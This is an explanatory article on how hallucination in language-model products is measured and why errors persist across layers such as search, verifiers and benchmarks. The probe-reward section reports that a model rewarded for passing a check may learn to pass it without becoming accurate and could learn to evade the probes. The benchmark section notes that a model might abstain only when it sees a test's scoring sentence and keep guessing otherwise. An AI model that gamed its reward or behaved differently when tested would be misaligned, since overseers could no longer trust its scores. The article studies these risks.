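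How often models abstain also depends on the form of the question. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions about five fields and found much more abstention than in HalluHard's long answers. Some of the art and research questions were about invented works, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as a painting in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Models guessed more often and abstained less when the work was obscure than when it was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains some trace of a real work, which is enough to prompt a guess. A test made only of invented names would therefore overstate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

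Tests that ask only single questions miss errors that appear later in a conversation. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, since some wrong references reappeared in later answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, while Opus repeated 10 of 256. Most models repeated fewer than a tenth of their wrong references, which seems too few to explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions were also meant to be specific, and specific questions are harder. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation because the task usually narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

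### Memory, search and reading scored separately

A model may recall facts well and still misread a document. Google's FACTS suite tests these skills separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models on 2,104 questions answered from memory, 1,884 questions answered with a search tool, and a set of long tasks completed using only a supplied document. A fourth part uses images.

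The memory questions reflect what users search for and can all be answered from Wikipedia, but none of five open models could answer them. The search questions usually need several steps. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. In the document tasks, a model might have to summarise a medical study or explain a court's decision without adding anything from memory. The table gives scores for seven of the models, with their rank among the 15 in brackets.

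| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 69.0% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) | 74.2% (1) |
| o3 | 57.1% (4) | 74.8% (4) | 36.2% (14) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5) | 77.7% (2) | 69.6% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% (9) | 60.0% (15) | 69.9% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% (10) | 73.2% (6) | 62.1% (5) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14) | 67.9% (7) | 58.3% (7) |

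The models rank differently on the memory, search and document tests. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the published scores of all 15 models, it is 0.23 between memory and search, 0.28 between memory and documents, and 0.04 between search and documents.

The last figure depends heavily on two models. Cheng and colleagues dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and they used Gemini models to remove easy questions from parts of the set. This may have put the Gemini 2.5 models, which came 13th and last, at a disadvantage. Without those two, the correlation rises to 0.54 between search and documents and to 0.47 between memory and search, but falls to 0.18 between memory and documents. Models that search well may therefore also tend to read documents well,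 but how well a model remembers facts does little to predict how faithfully it will follow a document.

The scores also change independently between successive models from the same company. From o3 to GPT-5, the document score nearly doubled, from 36.2% to 69.6%, while the memory score barely changed. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the memory and search scores rose by 13 and 20 points, but the document score fell by 5. A company whose assistant answers only from company files would have gained nothing on the document score by moving to the newer Gemini. It could also have used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored about as well on documents as Gemini 3 Pro despite a much lower memory score.

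Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model declines to answer rather than answering wrongly. On the memory questions, GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% and got about 16% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Opus declined only 14.0% and got about 55% wrong. On the search questions, each got about 10% wrong. The two sets contain different questions, so the drop in errors doesn't measure the effect of search on either model. But it does mean that someone building a search product would learn little about the product's error rate from a memory test.

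### Training in new facts or looking them up

When a model lacks a fact, its developer can fine-tune it on a document that contains the fact, or retrieve the document and supply it with the question. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two and found that fine-tuning helped somewhat, but retrieval did consistently better, both for facts in the models' pretraining data and for entirely new ones. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested twelve models on questions about people and things of varying fame. Fine-tuning raised accuracy at every level of fame, but retrieval was far more accurate, especially for the most obscure subjects.

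Those comparisons used older models and simpler ways of preparing the training text. The Active Reading experiments by Lin and colleagues found a smaller gap. Trained models did as well as models supplied with the document on the Wikipedia questions, at 66%, but worse on company filings, at 25% compared with 44%.

Both sides of that comparison are idealised. The trained model had studied only the relevant documents, and the other model always received the right one. A real search sometimes fails. Without training or a filing, the model got 6% right, so if a search finds the right filing with probability f and the model otherwise falls back on its 6%, its expected score is

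44f + 6(1 − f)

This equals 25 when f is 0.5, so for questions about filings, retrieval would beat training if it found the right filing more than half the time. For the Wikipedia questions, retrieval would have to succeed every time to match training, assuming the developer could keep the training material as narrow as in the experiment.

Retrieval should help most with facts newer than a model's training data, but neither HalluHard nor FACTS tests such facts. HalluHard's papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, while the training data runs to May 2025 for Opus 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. For FACTS, Cheng and colleagues considered using recent facts so that models would have to search, but decided against it because cut-off dates differ too much between models. They kept only search questions whose answers reviewers expected to stay the same for five years.

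Testing only on stable facts probably makes search look less useful than it is. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about stable facts right from memory and 90% with search, a gain of 10 points. If a fifth of the facts have changed since training, the model gets all of those wrong from memory, and its accuracy falls to 64%. If search works equally well on the changed facts, accuracy with search stays at 90% and the gain is 26 points. If search returns an outdated page for half of the changed facts, accuracy with search is 81% and the gain is 17 points. Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots suggest that outdated answers do occur, but its study did not compare the same model with search on and off.

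### Trained to search or merely given a search tool

HalluHard tested only two models with search, each using its own company's tool at the default settings. The comparison therefore includes the search engine, the software that extracts text from pages, and any training the developer gave the model in using them. A deployer that connected Opus to a different search engine might not get the 30.2% rate. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned. They did not test open models with search because those models' interfaces had no built-in search.

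Cheng and colleagues avoided differences between search engines by giving every model the same tool, Brave's search service, with the same description. But a model trained with a different tool may do worse with Brave's than it does in its developer's own product. A high score could reflect general skill at searching or just training with a tool similar to Brave's.

Testing models with the same tool doesn't explain why one uses it better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions while making slightly fewer searches, 3.4 per question versus 3.6. It might write better queries or read the results more carefully. It also knows more, so it has less to look up. A model that remembers who created *The Sopranos* can go straight to that writer's films, while another has to look up the name first and may get it wrong.

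A model rewarded in training for looking things up may handle questions badly when search is switched off, for example by guessing where it would normally have searched. Its score without search would then be lower than that of a similar model trained to work alone, and the difference between the two settings would exaggerate the value of search.

To separate the effect of training from that of the tool, researchers would need to test a model before and after training it to use search, each time with and without the tool. The TruthRL experiments by Wei and colleagues come close, but they use documents instead of a search tool. Documents raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 5.6 points before training and by 13.4 points after training with the three-way reward. Since the gain more than doubled once the model was trained to answer from documents, a test that only adds documents to an existing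 model may underestimate the benefit of retrieval.

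## How one layer can hide another layer's errors

A company that measures errors only in its finished product can see the error rate fall while a fault remains in one layer. Another layer may be compensating for the fault, or the errors may have moved to where neither readers nor the company's checks find them.

### Search that covers for guessing

Suppose two models each know the answers to half of a company's questions. On the other half, model A guesses wrongly and model B abstains. The company connects both to a search tool, and both answer correctly whenever the search works.

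| Share of questions on which search works | Wrong answers from A | Wrong answers from B | Abstentions from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 90% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The models look almost equally reliable if the company tests them while search works on 98% of questions. If it later cuts back on searches to save money, A's errors could rise from 1% to 20% with no change to the model. During a search outage, half of A's answers would be wrong.

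Users may not notice that search is missing. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the one they preferred. When Gemini 2.5 Pro without search was matched against various models with search, 40% of 315 votes went to the model with search, 29% went to Gemini, and the rest were ties. On a general chat site, the same study compared Gemini with and without search. The version with search got 26% of 544 votes and the version without got 28%, although voters favored search on factual lookups. A company that relied on overall satisfaction could therefore remove search and see little change in it.

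People who build and test models disagree about whether to judge a model without search. One objection to testing without search is that developers train their models to use it, so the test measures a setting many users never see. The FACTS results support this objection, since the models' scores from memory were poor predictors of their scores with a search tool.

Jackson and colleagues reply that a model with weak knowledge may search for the wrong thing, such as "Multi Client Persistence" when a question about MCP means "Model Context Protocol", a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Tests with search turned on already capture bad queries like this one. A stronger reason to test models without search is that products sometimes answer without searching. Suppose a product searches on 90% of questions and gets 4% of those wrong, but gets half of the rest wrong. The searched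 questions add 3.6 percentage points to its overall error rate and the unsearched ones add 5, so most of its errors come from the 10% of questions it answers without searching.

A deployer can measure the error rate, 50% in this example, by checking a sample of the answers that its product gave without searching. The figure should not come from a general memory test. A model usually skips the search when it is confident, so its error rate on those questions may be much lower than on a test of obscure facts.

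### Citations that few people open

Search can also leave errors where readers seldom look. In HalluHard, search removed most citations to nonexistent sources but left many claims whose cited sources were real but did not support them. A reader has to open the source to find such an error.

Few readers check the sources. When a Google results page had an AI summary, users clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, according to Pew survey data in TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. Experts can also be careless. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 41.5% of researchers copy reference entries without checking them and that 76.7% of peer reviewers do not inspect references thoroughly. The same invalid reference appeared in as many as 16 papers.

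Citations raise trust even when nobody checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one, and random links raised it less than relevant ones.

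Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, where checking meant hovering over a link to see its address. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers on nine public issues. Adding references increased trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or were invented or broken. Ding and colleagues may have found a difference because their random links were often about a different subject and so easier to spot.

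Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that marked the AI's confidence in each passage. The highlighting reduced trust, even when some of it marked high confidence. A company that designed its product to maximize trust ratings might therefore keep the invalid links and remove the warnings.

Training on user votes could have a similar effect. Miroyan and colleagues had a model judge whether each citation in about 800 conversations supported its claim. They estimated that irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning votes as supporting ones were (0.27 versus 0.29). This association may not be causal, because answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. But if a developer rewards a model for winning such votes, the model may learn to add citations whether or not they support the text.

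Helping readers check AI-written answers can make them worse at spotting errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to judge AI-written answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group saw the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong. The two middle columns below are calculated from the published averages.

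| Help provided | Accepted, of all answers | Caught, of wrong answers | Accepted, of right answers | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 74% | 91% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 81% | 84% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | about 40% | 98% | 25 |

Overall accuracy was 81–86% and did not differ significantly among the groups, because people with the AI explanation accepted nearly all the right answers. Their failure to catch wrong answers shows up only when right and wrong answers are scored separately.

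Irons and colleagues tested AI explanations under unfavorable conditions. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations, and it had been instructed to justify the answers. A verifier that presented evidence for and against each answer might do less harm. *Trust Me on This* (2026), another user study, found that trust did not always match the quality of the answers and that some participants ignored explanations when they felt they knew the topic.

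Even when readers check an answer, their check may not be independent. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. When participants checked its answers, they often used the same sources as Copilot. If one of those sources was wrong, they would probably have confirmed the error.

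### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are wrong, and two checks each miss 30% of the wrong drafts. If the checks are independent, the first leaves 6% of all drafts wrong and the second misses 30% of those, leaving 1.8%. But if the second check misses 80% of what the first one missed, 4.8% of all drafts remain wrong. Each check could still catch 70% of wrong drafts when tested alone, so separate tests would not reveal the difference.

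The result depends on the correlation between the checks' misses, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same drafts. When each check misses a share m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Real judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges used to label product listings. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family, such as models from one developer, and 0.34 across families. The table applies those figures to the example, assuming that missed errors are as correlated as judging errors in general.

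| Relationship between the two checks | ρ | Missed by the second check, of what the first missed | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 30% | 1.8% |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 54% | 3.2% |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 67% | 4.0% |
| The 80% example | 0.71 | 80% | 4.8% |
| Identical misses | 1 | 100% | 6.0% |

Choosing a second check from another family helps here, but it gives less than half of the further reduction that an independent check would.

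Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, run by Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Part of this agreement is probably because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but whatever the cause, a checking model that shares an error won't catch it.

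Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A deployer that replaces both its model and its checker with more accurate ones may therefore see fewer errors from each, but a larger share of those errors may be common to both. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that the models are different, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

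Shared errors also distort grades. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The grader marked a wrong option as correct whenever both models chose it. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked a correct answer wrong whenever their own answer was incorrect. A deployer that saves money by having a weak model check a strong one from memory could lose correct answers.

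More judges do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task close to a verifier's, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

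k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, but on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel.

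Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" were defensible readings. The panel in *SynthAVE* was also worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of its members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones, and reports that model family, prompt style and training seed do not fully explain their shared errors. The estimates vary with the task, but in all three studies unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent.

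Judges that answer from memory can share errors because they learned from similar text. Giving a verifier documents should reduce this problem, but if it searches the same web as the assistant, one false page can cause the same error in both. A company may gain more from a second source, such as its own records, than from a second model. Similarly, asking a single model the same question repeatedly does not reveal an error it makes every time.

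### A detector used as a reward

When developers reward a model for passing a check, it can learn to pass it without becoming more accurate, so its score on that check stops being independent evidence of accuracy.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) took this risk deliberately in *Features as Rewards* and tested for it. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Their method rewards the model Gemma 3 12B according to probes that read a model's activations. To train the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro find factual claims in long answers and check them with web search.

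The method uses separate probes for finding errors and for grading repairs. As Gemma writes, one probe locates each factual claim and another estimates whether it is false. If the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a short response in a separate exchange, keeping, withdrawing or correcting the claim. A third probe grades withdrawals and a fourth grades corrections. The reward is the grade multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response using the web.

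The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's response. If they read the new model's own activations, training could change those activations to raise the grade without making the text more accurate. With a frozen copy, the new model can improve its grade only by writing different text, though it could still learn wording that gets false claims a good grade.

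When Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim and the software kept the best, the complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from fewer errors in Gemma's first drafts, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Deploying the trained model without the probes would therefore reduce hallucinations by only 10%. The untrained model hallucinated about 31% less with the probes and inserted repairs, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the training.

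Prasad and colleagues tested whether the grading probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The chosen responses repaired nearly the same number of errors in both cases. The probes could therefore still rank responses after training, although the test covered only one training run.

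The error-finding probes were never part of the reward. On the trained model's answers with inserted repairs, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. They were still useful after training, but showing that training had not weakened them would require comparing their performance before and after it.

Gemini graded the final answers, which is a better test than the probes' own scores. When repairs were not inserted, it found about as many claims per answer as before training, so the model had not improved just by saying less. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, using much the same instructions and search tools. If it regularly labelled some kind of false claim as true, the probes could learn that error and the final grade would not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They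 also warn that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes.

### Measuring each layer

A company can expose these faults by publishing its error rate on the same questions for the full product and with each layer removed. Model A's error rate would then be listed as 1% with search and 50% without. Prasad and colleagues give this breakdown for their system, so readers can see that the trained model alone accounts for little of the 58%.

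The company should also log which layer caught each error. Suppose a verifier catches 85% of wrong drafts, and a model update raises the share of wrong drafts from 4% to 8%. The error rate that users see rises only from 0.6% to 1.2%. In a sample of 500 answers, that is 6 errors instead of 3, which could easily be chance. The verifier's log for the same 500 drafts would show about 34 catches instead of 17, a much clearer sign that the model has become worse.

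Errors that every check misses don't appear in the logs. In the example with two checks, 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and each check catches 140 of them. A standard way to estimate the total number of errors is to run both checks on every draft, multiply the number one catches by the number the other catches, and divide by the number that both catch. If the checks are independent, they catch 98 of the same errors, and the estimate is 140 × 140/98, which correctly gives 200. If the second check misses 80% of what the first misses, they catch 128 of the same errors, and the estimate is only 153. Together the checks catch 152, so the company would conclude that they missed about one error, when they missed 48.

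People therefore need to check a random sample of the answers that passed. In this example, a sample of 200 would contain about 11 errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend using verified answers to calibrate each model-judge pair, because a judge that scores one model accurately may overrate another.

At least one check should be kept out of training, both out of the reward and out of the labels for any detector that supplies the reward. The check also loses some of its value if the company uses it to choose among many versions of a model, because the chosen version may only be better at passing that check. Having people label a fresh sample for each release avoids most of these problems, but it is slow.

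## Benchmarks, shared ownership and the incentive to fix errors

A company may know which layer causes its errors and still not fix it, because the repair costs money and others bear most of the harm. A developer's main reason to reduce errors is to sell more, and published test scores help it win customers. If the tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, a more cautious model scores lower.

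### What the popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for answering "I don't know". Eight of the ten came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

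The exception was WildBench, in which models grade replies to real chat requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, probably including one that abstains, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An invented answer could therefore still score higher than "I don't know".

The survey covers only the leaderboards that people watched most in June 2025. HELM's wider collection includes questions to which "I don't know" is the right answer, such as a question about who planted a bomb when the only information about the suspects is their religion. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model can be well calibrated and still get every answer wrong.

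Scoring models only on accuracy can change which one looks better. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
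| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score with the question alone came from abstaining more often.

### Stating the penalty in the question

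Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which are questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. The rules might deduct three points for a wrong answer or, with the same effect on guessing, give an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer.

If the penalty for errors is hidden, no single rule for when to answer can score best under every possible penalty. Suppose two models know the same facts, but one answers whenever it is at least 50% sure and the other only when it is at least 75% sure. The first scores higher if an error loses one point, and the second if it loses three. A developer has to guess which penalty the test uses. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust its threshold and do well under both.

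*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding such rules to the main tests instead of creating more hallucination tests. It argues that even a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. The two-answer experiment supports the idea, because the check lowered accuracy when the question stated no rule but raised every model's score when the question stated one.

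Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to abstain when it sees the scoring sentence and keep guessing in ordinary use. A deployer can partly solve this by stating a penalty in the instructions sent with every question, but the model must still respond sensibly to it. The four models in the experiment still guessed too often when the stated penalty was high.

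Stating the penalty also means that the test doesn't measure whether a model can judge how harmful an error would be, which a good assistant has to do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, and users expect a model to recognise the difference. A test with hidden penalties that varied with the stakes would measure this, but its writers would have to agree on how harmful each error is. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstained also provides no category for a tentative answer such as "I would guess 25", which may be the most useful reply.

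Guessing is not always harmful. Jackson and colleagues argue that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in tasks such as coding. Kalai and colleagues count SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, among those that reward guessing. A failed software fix does little harm if the developer's own tests reject it, so the right penalty for failed attempts on SWE-bench may be small.

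Three of the four people who proposed open rubrics work or used to work at OpenAI, and developers benefit from blaming shared tests for hallucination. Leaderboards give developers a reason to reward guessing but don't force them to do so. Training experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues show that a developer can choose a reward that favors abstention or accurate confidence.

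### Hallucination rates after the scoring changed

AA-Omniscience offers a rough test of whether scoring changes behavior. The benchmark, released in November 2025, penalizes wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis then added it to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, that version dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered. One was MMLU-Pro, which Kalai and colleagues included in their survey.

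The table shows hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct) for successive models. Results marked with an asterisk are from the v1.1 questions and are not directly comparable with the rest.

| Company | Hallucination rates, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 88%, Gemini 3 Pro 88%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon 4%* |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 81%, GPT-5.5 86%, GPT-5.6 Sol 92%, GPT-6 Astra 51% |
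| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus 48%, Claude Opus 4.5 58%, Claude Fable 5.2 about 57%* |

Google's results fit the idea that scoring matters. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the rate did not change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. It then fell by 38 points in the next version, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's rate rose through two more releases before it dropped, and Anthropic's rose and then stayed about the same.

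The rate can also rise while users see fewer errors. It rose five points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but wrong answers fell from 49% to 37% of all questions because the newer model answered more questions correctly. Buyers can easily misread the figure. Even *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes Gemini 3 Pro's 88% rate as a share of all answers, although the model was wrong on about 40% of questions.

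The drop from Sol to Astra was a clear improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose by four points at the same time, so Astra did not just refuse more questions. These figures imply that wrong answers fell by at least 44% as a share of all questions, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

None of this shows that the benchmark caused the changes. Each new model also differed from the last in its training and often in its size. OpenAI had published its argument against accuracy-only scoring two months before AA-Omniscience appeared, and customers and lawsuits were also pushing developers to reduce errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, which slightly raised scores. In a better test, one developer would train two versions of a model, choosing settings for one by accuracy and for the other by net score, and compare them on ordinary user questions.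 This would also show whether abstaining extends beyond short questions that come with a warning against guessing.

### What the index now pays for

A developer that wants to rank highly cares about its overall index score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in version 5.0.1 of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. At those weights, cutting the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% adds about 2 points. That is enough to matter, because Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place when Artificial Analysis tested Astra.

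These weights set a threshold for guessing that differs from the net score's 50%. Let A be a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, both as fractions. If the model starts guessing on a few questions where it used to abstain, with probability p of being right, its index score rises only if

p > 1 / (1 + 2(1 − A) − H)

For a model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, the threshold is 51%. With GPT-5's original results (39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate), it would be 71%. With Fable 5.2's results, it is above 100%, so replacing an abstention with even a correct answer would lower the score.

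This happens because a correct answer reduces the hallucination rate's denominator. Fable's 57% is 12 wrong answers out of 21 responses that were not correct. If it also answered one of the other nine correctly, the rate would become 12/20, or 60%. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. Correcting a wrong answer would still improve both figures. A weight on the net score would avoid this, though it would fix the penalty at one point.

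Other parts of the index still encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up 10% of the index and gives credit only for correct answers. Artificial Analysis is stricter in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that it reports separately. Any task with a material hallucination scores zero on that test.

A developer might also train on the published questions. When Artificial Analysis launched v1.1, it found that 86 models' net scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points. It had just removed the 600 questions published with the original test, so the public questions in this comparison were new. The result shows that they are representative, but only later results can show whether developers have trained on them.

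### A published rate that changed within a day

Companies also report hallucination rates from their own tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to show that OpenAI later changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the originals. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original version and about a fifth in the changed one.

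OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, software and test run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Anthropic models' scores on a health test went up, so not every change to the post favored OpenAI. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the model's system card doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test, which affects how precise the measured rate is. With 500 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 6.0%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.6% to 4.8%.

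A few points of noise are a small problem for a score near 80%, but they can double or halve an error rate near 4%. As models improve, developers will need larger tests to show that one makes fewer errors than another. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies take the simpler step of saying what changed in a test when they revise a score.

### Who gains from a repair

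Test scores mostly affect developers. The other companies behind an AI product, and its users, have different reasons to reduce errors. The table is based on what each party sells or loses, and contracts between them can change these incentives.

| Party | Gain from fewer errors | Why it may leave errors in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | More customers and better scores from one repair | Deployers and users bear much of the harm |
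| Search provider | Keeps deployers that compare search results | A fee per query is the same whether or not the page is right, and users may blame the model |
| Deployer | Fewer complaints, refunds and corrections | It usually can't retrain the model, and many users don't notice errors |
| Verifier vendor | Sales to deployers that see it catch errors | Better models reduce demand for its product |
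| User | Avoids the harm directly | Checking takes time, and most layers are out of reach |

Users have the most direct interest in getting errors fixed but the least control over it. Their choices also put only weak pressure on the companies, since Li and Aral found in experiments that invented references raised trust about as much as valid ones.

### Three kinds of shared reliability

Even companies that all want a reliable product may do too little, because each hopes that another will do the work. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), modelled this problem for computer systems. Each party gets a value v if the system works and pays a cost c for each unit of effort, x. Its expected payoff is

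P(F)v − cx

where F combines everyone's efforts and P is the probability that the system works. Varian considers three ways to combine them:

- **Total effort:** F is the sum of the efforts, as when several builders thicken one city wall.
- **Weakest link:** F is the smallest effort, as when attackers get in at the lowest point of the wall.
- **Best shot, or best effort:** F is the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

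Model training and external verification are closest to total effort, because each makes the other less necessary. If 10% of drafts are wrong, reducing the share of them that a verifier misses from 20% to 10% removes errors from 1% of all answers. If better training has reduced wrong drafts to 2%, the same improvement removes errors from only 0.2% of answers. A deployer that expects a better model next year therefore has less reason to improve its verifier.

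Finding the right document and reading it correctly each make the other more valuable. If the model reads half of its documents correctly, raising search success from 60% to 90% adds 15 percentage points of well-supported answers. If it reads 95% correctly, the same improvement adds 28.5 points. A search provider therefore gains little from improving its results if the model often misreads them.

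Two verifiers that miss the same errors are an example of the best-shot case. If the better one catches everything the other does, the weaker one adds nothing. Real layers only approximate these three cases, and one product can contain all of them.

Invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Suppose x units of effort give a probability of 1 − e^(−x) that the product works. Success is worth $4 million to the developer and $10 million to the deployer. A unit of effort costs the developer $0.5 million and the deployer $1 million. If c is the cost of a unit of effort and v is the value of success, a party working alone stops when the probability reaches 1 − c/v, which is 87.5% for the developer and 90% for the deployer.

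| Case | Each party decides for itself | They maximize their combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90%, all from the deployer | 96.4%, all from the developer |
| Weakest link | 87.5%, with equal effort from both | 89.3%, with equal effort from both |

When the outcome depends on total effort, the deployer does all the work because it has the higher ratio of value to cost, even though the developer could do the same work at half the cost. When the outcome depends on the weakest link, the party with the lower ratio sets the limit, and extra effort by the deployer would be wasted. The 87.5% is the best stable outcome. Lower outcomes are also stable, because neither party gains by working harder than the other.

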